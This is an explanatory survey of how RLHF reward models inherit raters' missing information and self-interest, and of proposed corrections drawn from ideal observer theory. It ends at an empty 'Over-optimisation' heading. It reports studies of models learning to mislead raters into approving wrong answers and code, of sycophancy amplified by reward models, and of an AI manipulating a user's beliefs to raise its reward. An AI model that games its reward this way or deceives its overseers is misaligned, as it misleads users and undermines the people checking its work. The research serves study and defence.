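# Correcting learned approval from human raters for missing information and self-interest

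## From a rater's choice to a reward model's score

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its outputs. A person, called a rater, compares two outputs and picks the better one. Developers collect many thousands of these picks, train a second model to predict them, and then train the AI to produce outputs that the second model scores highly. The method suits goals that nobody can write down as a formula, such as writing a good summary, because most people can still say which of two summaries they prefer.

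Raters often lack facts that bear on these comparisons, and some stand to gain or lose from the result. The second model, known as the reward model, learns their errors and interests along with their values, because their choices reflect all three. Researchers have proposed correcting for this by modelling what raters believed, informing them better, giving some raters more weight than others, and changing the rules and payments under which they work.

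### The steps of RLHF

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) set the pattern that most later work follows. Raters watched pairs of one- to two-second clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game and took three to five seconds to choose the clip they preferred. One neural network learned to predict their choices by scoring the clips, while another learned to act in ways that raised the predicted score. About an hour of human feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip, which is hard to specify in code.

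Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the pattern to GPT-3, then OpenAI's main language model, with a team of about 40 contractors. First the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate sample answers written by the contractors. Next the contractors ranked between four and nine outputs for the same prompt. A ranking of nine yields 36 pairs, each with a preferred and a rejected output. Such pairs are called preference data. The researchers used them to train a reward model, a language model with a new last layer that returned a single number for a prompt and an output instead of more text. Finally, GPT-3 answered further prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and reinforcement learning shifted GPT-3 toward answers with higher scores. A penalty for drifting from the starting model kept GPT-3's answers close to the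 kind that the reward model scores accurately.

Raters today include both professionals and members of the public. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes developers' large contracts with data companies, as well as chat products that show a user two answers and ask which is better. Developers also use AI-generated preferences, but outsiders do not know in what proportion. Lambert cautions that the chosen answer is only better than the rejected one, and both may be wrong.

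### The Bradley-Terry model

Preference data contain choices and no scores. Most reward models get from one to the other with the Bradley-Terry model, a rule from 1952 under which the chance of choosing one output over another depends on the difference between their scores:

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta (r_A - r_B)}}$$

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two outputs, and β (beta) is the rationality parameter, which measures how reliably a rater picks the one they value more. Christiano and colleagues compare the rule to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other.

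Suppose that 100 raters see the same two answers and 73 of them choose A. The odds in favour of A are 73 to 27, or about 2.7 to 1. Solving the formula for the score difference gives

$$r_A - r_B = \frac{1}{\beta} \ln \frac{0.73}{0.27} \approx \frac{0.99}{\beta}$$

so with β at 1, answer A scores about 1 point above answer B. An even split would give a difference of 0. A rate of 88 percent corresponds to about 2 points and a rate of 95 percent to about 3.

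Training reaches the same number by trial and adjustment. The reward model receives a penalty for each recorded choice, which Lambert gives as the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to that choice. In the example, the average penalty is 0.69 if the two scores are equal, 0.58 if A leads by 1 point and 0.86 if A leads by 3. Widening the lead from 1 point to 3 lowers the total penalty on the 73 choices for A, but raises the total on the other 27 by more, because the model then gives those choices a very low probability.

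Only the differences between scores affect how likely each choice is. Adding 10 to every score leaves these probabilities unchanged, so the zero point is a convention. Ouyang and colleagues set it so that the sample answers their contractors wrote scored 0 on average.

Real pairs seldom get 100 raters. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained a model to summarise Reddit posts and usually collected one choice per pair. A reward model compensates by pooling data across pairs. If outputs with some feature, such as greater length or a confident tone, tend to be chosen across thousands of unrelated comparisons, the model learns to score outputs with that feature higher.

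Several corrections work by changing the rationality parameter, β. At β = 0, a rater chooses at random. As β grows, the rater picks the higher-valued output more reliably. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020), which uses this rule for many kinds of human feedback, also allows negative values for a person who tends to pick the worse option, and calls the extreme case "anti-rational". The observed 73 percent fits a difference of 1 point at β = 1 and a difference of half a point at β = 2 equally well, because choices alone determine only the product of β and the difference. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that estimating β therefore requires a calibration case with known rewards, and that the plain Bradley-Terry model assumes a value of 1.

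A wrong guess has a cost. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) found that overestimating β does particular harm, since the learner then takes a person's slips for deliberate choices. Estimating β from the person's behaviour helped, even for some errors that were systematic. But a low β only tells the learner to trust a rater less. It carries no information about which way the rater's errors run. (Many papers also write β for the weight of the penalty on drifting from the starting model. That is a different quantity.)

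*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduces a method, DPO, that fits the same preference data with the same Bradley-Terry rule but trains the AI directly, without a separate reward model. DPO replaces the reward model's score with a measure of how much more probable an output is under the AI being trained than under the starting model. Training raises this measure for chosen outputs relative to rejected ones.

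### True value, human approval and learned approval

Three quantities are easy to confuse here.

- **True value** is how good an output is by the standard that the training ought to serve.
- **Human approval** is the judgement that a rater gives, with the facts, time and interests the rater has.
- **Learned approval** is the score that the reward model gives as its prediction of human approval.

For example, a summary of a tenancy agreement that leaves out a penalty clause has low true value to the tenant. A rater who has not read the agreement finds the summary clear and complete, so human approval is high. The reward model, trained on thousands of choices in favour of summaries that look clear and complete, also scores it highly, so learned approval is high too.

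Learned approval can mispredict human approval. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that trained preference models' choices differed from the human majority's in 39.4 percent of tests built around known biases. A more accurate reward model would narrow that gap but would not help the tenant, whose problem is the gap between human approval and true value. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, list this second gap among the method's fundamental limits, because developers train reward models to reflect what people approve of rather than what benefits them.

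Reported accuracy figures measure only the first gap. Ouyang and colleagues' reward models predicted the choices of raters outside their training data 69.6 percent of the time, while the contractors agreed with one another 72.6 percent of the time, so the models predicted human approval about as well as one contractor could predict another's choices. These figures don't measure whether the contractors chose well, and the researchers say that their procedure aligns the AI to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly the contractors and themselves. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, likewise treat a reward model as a target for optimisation rather than an accurate representation of human values.

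Nobody observes true value directly, so corrections aim instead for the judgement a rater would give if they knew the relevant facts and gave no weight to their own interests.

### Missing facts and personal stakes

An assistant answers a question about a medicine and cites a clinical trial. The trial found no benefit, but the assistant reports one. The rater sees a confident answer with a link, does not open the link, and prefers that answer to a plainer one with the correct result.

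Raters are often in this position. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, point out that ChatGPT's users give its answers a thumbs up or down without seeing the online content the system had access to. There is also evidence that users reward citations without checking them. *Search Arena* (2025), an analysis of users' choices between AI answers that draw on web search, estimated each citation's effect on preference at 0.29 if it supported the claim beside it and 0.27 if it was irrelevant. Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect.

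The other fault, self-interest, can occur even when the rater has all the relevant facts. Suppose a rater who owns a shop that sells one brand of running shoes asks for advice on running shoes, and of two answers picks the one that recommends that brand. The rater has a stake, meaning something to gain or lose personally from the output or from how the trained model behaves. The choice may be a deliberate attempt to win customers, or years of selling the shoes may have sincerely convinced the rater that they are the best. Either way, the data entry consists of a prompt, two outputs, and a mark for the winner, and it looks just like one left by a well-informed runner with no stake.

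### Random slips and shared errors

Hiring more raters corrects some errors. Suppose that raters can check the source in the medicine example, but each still picks the wrong answer 30 percent of the time through haste or a stray click, independently of the others. In a second case, no rater can see the misreading, and the confident tone persuades each of them 70 percent of the time. The table shows how often a majority vote picks the sound answer in each case.

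| Number of raters | Independent slips | Misreading hidden from everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 30% |
| 3 | 78% | 22% |
| 11 | 92% | 8% |
| 101 | over 99.99% | under 0.01% |

With hidden facts, each extra rater makes the wrong verdict more certain.

In practice, adding raters helps modestly. Stiennon and colleagues found that single raters agreed with the researchers 72 percent of the time, and that the majority of three agreed 77 percent of the time. Independent errors at the same rate would have raised the majority's agreement to about 81 percent. Shared errors or a mix of easy and hard pairs could explain the shortfall. The comparison is rough, since the researchers agreed with each other only 73 percent of the time.

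Raters can share an error without conferring. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) makes this point about raters who work under strain. The paper proposes this effect of strain as a hypothesis and does not measure it, but the statistical argument holds generally. Errors that centre on zero average out with more data, while a consistent bias in one direction remains even when every rater works alone. One shopkeeper among a thousand raters therefore matters little, and rival shopkeepers partly offset each other, but a shared bias matters more in a panel drawn from a single trade. Hidden facts are likely to be a worse problem still, because the same screen hides the same source from every rater.

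A reward model fits its scores to how often raters choose each answer, not just to which answer most of them choose, and random errors affect those scores differently from errors that raters share. Suppose the sound answer is worth 1 point more than the flawed one, so that informed raters choose it 73 percent of the time. If one rater in ten answers at random, the rate falls to about 71 percent and the fitted difference to about 0.9, but the sound answer still scores higher. If instead the flawed answer's confident tone makes it seem 2 points better to every rater, only 27 percent choose the sound answer, and the reward model scores the flawed answer 1 point higher. Collecting more choices doesn't correct this error; it only makes the estimate of that 27 percent more precise, from within about 4 percentage points with a hundred choices to within half a point with ten thousand.

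Balancing the topics doesn't help either. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses raters who favour answers that agree with the person asking. Such raters lean left on one prompt and right on the next, so a dataset that covers both sides of every debate looks balanced. But a reward model can still learn from it that agreement is good.

*BA-DPO* (Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi, 2026) proves that raters' choices can't separate an error they all share from an output's real score. In its model, each rater sees the real score plus a personal bias if the output has some feature, such as a confident tone. If we add 2 points to the real score of every output with that feature and subtract 2 from every rater's bias, each choice keeps exactly the same probability. The choices can show that one rater is more biased than another, provided that shared comparisons link the raters, but they leave the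 average bias undetermined. Standard training has no term for bias, so any bias the raters share goes into the learned score as if it were a value.

Ferrara and colleagues also simulated 60 raters who judged answers signed with first names that signal gender and race. The average rater leaned about 1 point toward the favoured names, which again means choosing them 73 percent of the time when the answers are equally good. A model that began by using both kinds of name equally often put a probability of 0.96 on the favoured kind after DPO. Their method removed 81 to 95 percent of that shift. It requires someone to name the feature in advance, and then either accept the starting model's rate for it or set another. They write that this choice is a normative one, which the raters' labels don't determine.

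## The informed and impartial judgement that corrections aim at

Ferrara and colleagues could remove a shared bias only after someone had decided what an unbiased result would look like. Other corrections require a similar decision, because a developer who adjusts a rater's choice needs some account of what the rater should have chosen. The usual proposed standard is an informed and impartial judgement, which philosophers developed long before AI as an account of what makes actions right or wrong.

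### From Hume's general point of view to Firth's ideal observer

Harman (1986), in *Moral Agent and Impartial Spectator*, traces the idea to the eighteenth-century Scottish philosophers Francis Hutcheson, David Hume and Adam Smith. They explored the view that an act is right or wrong because of how an impartial spectator would react to it, much as a tomato is red because of how it looks to people with normal sight.

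In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), Hume observed that we feel more sympathy for a friend than for a stranger, yet we don't think that a person's character improves as the person moves closer to us. He explained this by arguing that we correct our feelings by taking up a general point of view. We set aside our own position and judge a person's character by its effects on the people who deal with that person.

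Smith's *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759) describes an impartial and well-informed spectator whom we imagine watching our conduct. In Smith's best-known illustration of the effect of a personal stake, a man who expected to lose his little finger tomorrow would not sleep tonight, but he would sleep soundly after hearing that an earthquake had swallowed China. Yet hardly anyone would let those millions die to save a finger. Smith attributes this to the imagined spectator, who reminds us that we are one person among many.

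Roderick Firth turned the spectator into a definition in a 1952 paper, *Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer*. For Firth, to call an act wrong is to say that any ideal observer would react to it in a certain way. Campbell (2018), in *The Benevolent Ideal Observer Theory*, lists the traits that Firth gave this observer, who is:

- omniscient, which for Firth meant knowing all the facts other than moral ones
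- omnipercipient, or able to imagine all those facts vividly, including how events feel to the people they affect
- disinterested, with nothing to gain or lose in the particular case
- dispassionate, with no feelings for particular people that would tilt the verdict
- consistent from one case to the next
- in other respects an ordinary human being.

Omniscience and omnipercipience correct for missing facts, and disinterest and dispassion correct for having a stake. Firth deliberately left out love and compassion because he doubted that they make anyone a better judge, apart from the knowledge and disinterestedness that tend to come with them. Campbell disagrees and makes benevolence, an impartial care for the welfare of conscious creatures, a defining trait of the observer. The disagreement matters for AI training because a rater who has all the facts and no stake could still be callous,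 since correcting for ignorance and self-interest doesn't change the rater's other values.

In *The artificial moral advisor*, Giubilini and Savulescu accept that consequence. They describe an AI adviser that is disinterested, dispassionate and consistent, like Firth's observer, but reasons from the user's own principles. Two users with different principles could therefore get different advice about the same case.

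### Harsanyi's equal chance

The economist John Harsanyi found a way to put impartiality into numbers. In 1955 he separated a person's personal preferences, which cover everything the person wants, from the ethical preferences the person has when making an effort to be impartial. To find the ethical ones, Harsanyi suggested, imagine choosing between two states of society with an equal chance of turning out to be anyone in them. If U_i is the utility of person i, meaning a number for how well things go for that person, the value of a state with n people is

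$$V = \frac{1}{n}\,(U_1 + U_2 + \dots + U_n)$$

The shopkeeper prefers answers that recommend the one brand of running shoe the shop sells. Suppose an AI gives this recommendation to 1,000 runners. The shopkeeper gains 50 units of utility, and each runner loses 1 because another shoe would have suited them slightly better. The shopkeeper's personal preference is for the recommendation. But someone with an equal chance of being any of the 1,001 people would expect a result of (50 − 1,000)/1,001, or about −0.95 units, so the shopkeeper's ethical preference is against it. The shopkeeper's gain still counts, with the same weight as anyone else's gain or loss.

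Harsanyi also proved a theorem that leads to a similar formula. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) explains how researchers apply it to AI. If each person and the AI obey the standard axioms of expected utility, and the AI prefers one outcome to another whenever everybody does, then the AI's utility must be a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities. The theorem does not specify the weights, and Harsanyi used the equal-chance argument to make them equal. That step assumes the chooser is neutral about risk. Someone who dreaded ending up as the worst-off person would give that person more weight.

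The theorem also requires everyone to hold the same beliefs, and the equal-chance device does nothing to correct false ones. Suppose the shopkeeper sincerely believes that the brand suits every runner and so counts each runner as gaining 1. The sum is then (50 + 1,000)/1,001, or about +1.05, and the shopkeeper approves of the recommendation with a clear conscience. Impartiality helps only once the facts are right. (Experimenters have also had real people judge without knowing which position they will hold.)

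### The Marshall hypothesis

Firth's observer is imaginary, but some claims about what informed people would think can be tested. US Supreme Court Justice Thurgood Marshall made one in *Furman v. Georgia*, a 1972 death penalty case. He wrote that most Americans lacked the information needed to judge the death penalty, and that with better information they would find it "shocking, unjust, and unacceptable". He returned to the claim in a 1976 dissent, and it became known as the Marshall hypothesis.

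Austin Sarat and Neil Vidmar tested it that year. They asked people for their opinion of the death penalty, gave some of them essays about its use and effects, and then asked again. Support fell among those who read the essays, though it fell less among those who wanted retribution. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg (2021), in *How AI Can Aid Bioethics*, treat the study as a confirmation and conclude more generally that statistics can show what people would believe under better conditions as well as what they believe now.

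The exception is as useful as the main result. Learning that executions don't deter murder gives people a reason to reconsider if they support executions as a deterrent, but not if they think murderers deserve to die. Information can correct the part of a judgement that depends on facts, and the disagreement that remains is closer to a difference in values. But whoever writes the essays has a lot of influence over the result, so slanted essays would make a test of this kind unfair.

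### Predicting an ideal judgement about kidneys

Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg want an AI to make such predictions for hospitals. They describe a transplant surgeon who was woken at 3 a.m. and had a few minutes to decide which patient would get a dead donor's kidney. The surgeon was groggy, had no time to read the patients' charts, and presumably liked some patients more than others. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg's method, which draws on Firth, aims to predict what the surgeon would decide if informed, rational and impartial.

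The researchers begin by asking people which features of a patient should influence who gets a kidney, and which should not. Answers to the second question provide a list of what people themselves regard as biases. The researchers then remove duplicates, clarify vague answers, add features that ethicists have proposed, and ask new participants to check the list. In early surveys, the vast majority said that race, gender, religion, political beliefs and wealth should not count. Almost everyone said that urgency, time on the waiting list and the likelihood of a successful transplant should count. Participants were divided over criminal records, mental health and the number of dependants.

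People are better at naming relevant features than at saying how much weight each deserves, so the researchers infer the weights from choices. Participants see pairs of patients whose features conflict, such as one who has waited longer and one who would live longer after a kidney transplant. They give the kidney to one patient or flip a coin, and the coin flips show which differences they consider too small to matter.

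The researchers then use machine learning to fit a model to each participant's choices, and test it on choices they held back. Because the model uses features that participants named, a reader can see why it selects one patient over another. It may also capture interactions between features. For instance, having five children might count in a patient's favour, but not if the patient has a conviction for child abuse.

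At this point the model predicts people's actual decisions, including their mistakes. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg propose a separate correction for each source of error, so that the model predicts what people would decide without those mistakes.

Researchers can correct for ignorance by quizzing participants on what they know, or by giving them different amounts of information, from none to a lot, and comparing their choices. Suppose that 60 percent of participants with no information about the causes of kidney disease choose another patient over a former heavy drinker for a transplant, but only 45 percent of those with a lot of information do. The corrected model would predict the choices of the better-informed group. Randomly assigning how much information participants get gives better evidence than a quiz, because people who already know a lot about transplants include nurses and patients'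 relatives, who may judge differently for reasons unrelated to knowledge.

Researchers can test whether too much detail confuses participants by showing them patients who differ in three, six or nine features. If someone gives a feature great weight only when there are nine, the amount of detail may have confused them. But the extra features may instead have given them a good reason to weigh it differently, and the two explanations are hard to tell apart.

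To reduce bias, researchers can hide from participants the features that people say should not count. A postcode may still stand in for race, so researchers would also compare the chances of a black patient and an otherwise similar white patient, and correct for any gap. They need data on race to do this, even though participants don't see it.

Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg present these corrections as a plan and have not tested all of them. They treat the predicted verdict as evidence about which decision is right, not as what makes it right. A surgeon can be more confident if the verdict matches their own view, and has a reason to stop and think if it doesn't. The correction also appeals to people's own standards. If a participant changes a decision after learning something, and agrees that it was relevant, the participant has reason to prefer the later decision. A rater who picked the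 confident answer about a medicine, and then read the trial it misreported, would be in the same position.

### An AI that acts on predicted approval

Paul Christiano, the first author of the 2017 paper on learning from human preferences, proposed an AI that would use such a prediction to choose its actions. His *Abstract approval-direction* describes an agent that picks the action a with the highest V(a), where V(a) is how good the human operator would consider that action "upon reflection".

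The agent relies on judgements of actions, whereas most accounts of an ideal AI rely on judgements of outcomes. To evaluate a whole future that might span billions of years, the operator would have to settle every open question about what people should value, but Christiano argues that the operator needs to know only what the AI knows to evaluate a single action. For example, if an AI must choose between two boxes, one of which holds a diamond, the operator has to judge which box is more likely to hold it given the AI's evidence, but doesn't have to find out where it is.

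It can even be harmful for raters to know more than the AI. Suppose an AI can drive across a bridge with a 1 percent chance of collapse, or take a slower road. Raters who know whether the bridge will hold prefer the bridge in 99 cases out of 100. Under the Bradley-Terry model with β at 1, the bridge scores ln 99, or about 4.6 points, above the road, and the AI learns to cross. The raters' choices show which option turned out better, but not how terrible a collapse would be. Raters who know only the 1 percent figure can weigh a possible disaster against a few minutes saved, and choose the road. An informed judgement of a decision the AI makes under uncertainty should therefore use the evidence available at the time.

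Approval-direction may also offer some protection against deception. Byrnes (2026), in *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics*, contrasts an AI that aims for a high rating later with one that checks each plan against what its overseer would think of the plan now. The first can gain by tricking the overseer, but the second will usually reject the trick because the overseer disapproves of being tricked. Byrnes likens the second AI to a man who is proud of his honesty because someone he admires values honesty. The man would love that person's praise but wouldn't want to win it by lying.

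Byrnes sees two unsolved problems. The AI would probably need billions or trillions of plan evaluations, far more than people could carry out. A learned model therefore has to stand in for the overseer, and its verdicts may differ from the overseer's. The overseer may also know too little to judge a plan in advanced physics. Christiano worries that real training would have to replace unlimited reflection with something like a week of work with AI assistants, which may not leave a person well enough informed. He also worries that an AI might find actions that distort the operator's judgement merely by being displayed.

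Christiano acknowledges that "the operator" and "upon reflection" still need definitions. The proposal also leaves out impartiality. A shopkeeper who had every relevant fact and weeks to reflect could still approve of the answer that sells more shoes.

### Objections to full information

In the mid-1990s several philosophers criticized theories that define a person's good as what the person would want with full information. David Sobel argued that no single person could know what it is like to live every possible life. Someone who has sampled many ways of living, for example, can't also know what it is like to grow up in one tradition and never hear of another. Connie Rosati argued that absorbing so much information would change a person's character, and asked why the actual person should accept the verdicts of someone so different. Don Loeb raised related doubts.

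In 1986, Peter Railton had already given part of a reply to Rosati's objection. On his account, the informed self advises the actual self on what to want, given the actual self's limits. This covers cases where the two selves have different needs, as when an expert no longer needs a textbook that a beginner does. It doesn't fully answer Rosati, since a person may still wonder why this adviser deserves trust.

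A narrower target avoids much of the trouble. In the medicine example, we need to know what the rater would choose after reading one trial, which would not turn them into someone they wouldn't recognize. The objections are more serious for an AI that advises people on how to live.

Another worry is that we can't know what an ideal observer would think. Geoffrey Sayre-McCord argues, in a discussion of Hume, that people cannot even begin to anticipate the observer's reactions, so they can't use them as a common standard. Kawall (2006), in *On the Moral Epistemology of Ideal Observer Theories*, replies that we can predict a judge's reactions without sharing its point of view, much as we can predict a bat's behaviour without using echolocation. Our predictions need to be reliable rather than certain, and we can improve them by ordinary methods such as talking to other people, which can expose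 biases we don't notice in ourselves.

Kawall's reply leaves a practical difficulty, because nobody can collect an ideal observer's answers to compare with the model's predictions. A developer can check predictions for the narrower target by showing the missing facts to a sample of raters and comparing their choices with those the model predicted informed raters would make.

### Judges whose values change

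New information sometimes changes what people care about as well as what they believe. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) model this by making a person's scores for an AI's actions depend on the person's state of mind. In one example, an AI can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. He scores the first exposure at −100, but it makes him a believer, and he scores each later exposure at +100. If the AI adds up the scores Bob gives at the time, the total is 0 after two exposures and +100 after three, so over a longer period its best policy is to convert Bob and keep him converted.

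Bob as he was at the start would want the AI never to do this, while Bob the believer would want it always to, so no policy is best by both standards. Carroll and colleagues call this normative ambiguity. They point out that a different story with the same numbers can make the influence look good. For example, if the AI offered music lessons that Bob first hated and then loved, many people would side with the later Bob. We therefore can't tell from the numbers alone which Bob is the better judge.

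Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for deciding whose scores count. One is to treat a single state of mind as the correct one. They place proposals to correct for cognitive biases under this rule, and an informed and impartial judgement belongs there too. They object first that the designer has to make a moral choice about which state is correct, and second that serving the chosen state can push a person out of it. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet. An AI serves this ambition by motivating him to become one, and he then hates the life.

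Their own, more cautious rule permits a policy only if every version of the person that could arise considers it at least as good as doing nothing. In Bob's case, the rule permits only doing nothing. A rule like this rarely does harm, but it would block a lot of useful help.

These results limit the test that Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg rely on, in which a person learns something and agrees that it was relevant. Bob the believer would say that the conspiracy theories were highly relevant. So the information must also be true, and preferably the person would have called it relevant before learning it. The result of a clinical trial meets both conditions for most raters, while hours of one-sided argument may meet neither, even if the rater is grateful afterwards.

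### Norms for a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept informed preferences as a partial solution for cases where people change their minds by learning or thinking harder. But people's preferences also change through drift, deliberate choice, or adaptation to oppressive conditions, and the new preferences are then no better informed than the old ones. They also write that it is unclear how anyone could turn ideal observer theory into a working procedure.

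Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that an AI should follow norms that suit its role. A good assistant does not presume to know exactly what a person wants. It leaves hard choices to the person and helps them choose with better information, and it may refuse a request to harm someone else. They argue that RLHF already works partly in this way, even if its users describe it differently. Developers usually ask raters which output is more helpful, harmless or truthful, not which one they would like for themselves, so the answers serve as evidence about a standard.

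A clear role makes impartiality easier to ask for. If a developer asks the shopkeeper which answer would help this runner most, the shop's profits are clearly irrelevant. But a norm doesn't supply missing facts, so a rater who is told to reward truthfulness but hasn't read the trial will still reward the answer that misreports it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want everyone affected to negotiate the norms, but those people have interests of their own. Role norms therefore change the question that raters answer, but answering it well still requires the facts and impartiality.

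### When a stake should count

Firth's observer has no stake in anything, but an AI sometimes needs to learn about a rater's stake. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg discuss cancer patients deciding whether to join an early trial of a new treatment. Such trials rarely bring patients much benefit, and those who join often have unrealistically high hopes. A correction should supply the real odds. Some patients would still join, however low the odds, and others would change their minds. The correction should not remove a patient's concern for their own survival, because informed consent exists partly to protect that interest.

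Suppose a patient waiting for a kidney helps write the rule that decides who gets one. Every judge should consider the patient's need as part of urgency. But the patient's preference for a rule that puts them first is no further evidence that the rule is good. Although a person's interest in their own affairs is evidence of value, their interest in a ruling about other people is a source of bias.

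Harsanyi's formula gives the same result. When an output affects only the rater, n is 1, and the impartial value is the rater's own utility. When it affects the shopkeeper and 1,000 runners, the shopkeeper's utility still counts, but with a weight of 1 in 1,001, and any extra weight the shopkeeper gives it is bias.

Concern for family and friends complicates the aim of impartiality. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that a parent's concern for a child is part of what the parent values, not just a means to something else. An assistant that helps the parent plan the child's week should take that concern seriously. If the same parent judges which children get places at a school, that concern becomes favouritism, which Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg count among the biases to correct.

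Raters with a stake in a question can also know more about it. A wheelchair user who compares two answers about accessible hotels stands to gain from good advice and is more likely than other raters to notice that one answer ignores the width of the bathroom door. Excluding everyone with a stake would lose that knowledge. A better correction would keep what the rater knows and remove only the excess weight on the rater's own interests.

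The hardest cases come from chat products, where users judge answers to their own questions. When a tenant approves of a summary of their own tenancy agreement, their stake belongs in the judgement. But if the developer uses that approval to train a model for everyone, it also affects the summaries that other people get. A landlord might approve of a summary because it plays down the penalty clause to the tenants who will read it. That approval reflects what the landlord wants and is poor evidence of what a tenant needs, so the developer has to know who will rely on the answer before deciding how much either person's stake should count.

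## How learned approval, human approval and true value come apart

Even after researchers decide whose approval should count, human approval can still differ from true value, and learned approval can still differ from human approval. Researchers can find the reward model's mistakes by asking more raters, but to find the raters' own mistakes, they need another way of knowing which outputs are good.

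### When raters approve of wrong answers

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested models of 7 billion parameters, which are small by current standards, on two tasks with checkable answers. In the reading task, a model picked one of two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Groups of three to five people, working without a time limit, had already determined the correct answers. In the programming task, a model wrote a program, which counted as correct if it passed a full set of tests, about 34 on average.

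The researchers compared each model before and after reinforcement learning. For the reading task, they tried two reward models, one trained on people's ratings of similar arguments and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare two AI answers. They had too few ratings of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded the model when its program passed the two easiest tests. This imitated the raters in a pilot study, who mostly checked a program with two or three simple tests they wrote themselves.

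People then judged the outputs without knowing which model had produced them. Thirty-five experienced readers, hired through the freelancing site Upwork, could see the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or nearly 4,000 words, more than most people can read in three minutes. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it. Both groups were paid more for correct judgments.

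| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | Raters' verdicts that were wrong | Wrong outputs that raters approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three settings. The last column covers only the questions that a model got wrong both before and after training, so it isolates how convincing the wrong outputs were. In the first row, raters judging the trained model did worse than chance. The raters weren't trying less hard, since readers used the full three minutes in both conditions and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's work. When the researchers rewarded correctness itself, the models became more accurate,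 and their wrong outputs misled people far less often.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and concluded that errors in the set-up may explain much of this result. The training code cut each passage to fewer than 500 tokens. Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o to check the shortened passages and found that 86 to 88 percent of the questions could no longer be answered from them. The reward models never received the passage. A model trained this way can't learn to answer correctly, so training could only make its arguments sound better.

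They reran the Chatbot Arena setting with a newer model that reasoned before it answered, and gave the full passage to both the model and the reward model. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent. When they shortened the passage again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. They did not rerun the other two settings or repeat the human evaluation. Wen and colleagues told them that the limit on information was deliberate, because real raters can't check long texts either, but the paper doesn't mention this.

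The raters' verdicts are still good measurements of those particular models. People approved more wrong answers after the models were trained against a reward model that could not check the answers. But the study doesn't show how often ordinary training has this effect, and the rerun suggests that the effect can disappear when the model and the reward model both have the facts. Chandna and colleagues don't dispute the general risk, which they write has already appeared in products trained on their users' ratings.

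### When the reward model mispredicts raters

A reward model may also favour features that raters don't. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, the source of the 39.4 percent disagreement rate given earlier, tested five: length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and vagueness. For each feature, an AI system rewrote an answer to add more of it, then rewrote the result to remove the addition. Both versions were rewrites, so the main difference between them was the feature itself.

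For each feature, three raters judged each of 100 such pairs. On average, the amount of the feature correlated at −0.12 with the raters' choices and +0.36 with those of a strong reward model, so raters slightly disliked features that the model clearly rewarded.

Disagreement varied widely around the average. The reward models' rankings differed from those of most raters in more than half of the pairs for jargon and vagueness, but in only about 15 percent for list formatting. The models scored sycophantic answers higher about as often as people preferred them, though not always in the same pairs. Predicting human approval more accurately would therefore do little to reduce sycophancy, because much of it comes from the raters.

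The training data contain weaker versions of some of these preferences. When only one of two answers used jargon, raters chose the one with jargon 54.4 percent of the time. They may have chosen many of those answers for other reasons, such as accuracy, which a reward model detects less easily than technical words. After the researchers added training pairs in which the rejected answer had more of an unwanted feature, the reward model's average disagreement with raters fell from 39.4 to 32.5 percent. But disagreement on sycophancy and list formatting rose by 4 to 5 percentage points.

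Newer reward models have similar faults. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five, including the one at the top of a leading benchmark. When a wrong suggestion from the user was added to questions that each model could answer correctly by itself, the models favoured the user's wrong answer in 24 to 63 percent of cases. They also picked correct answers 22.6 percent less often, on average, when those answers began by expressing doubt.

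Some developers curated their training data to stop reward models from favouring long answers. Several of these models overcorrected and sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one. Fein and colleagues reduced the errors over length and doubt by finding the pattern of internal activity associated with each feature and subtracting it. This failed for agreement with the user, because removing harmful agreement also removed helpful agreement. Correcting one fault may also push training toward another. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites evidence that length and sycophancy are closely linked inside reward models, and that an AI trained to exploit either one also shows more of the other.

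### Over-optimisation

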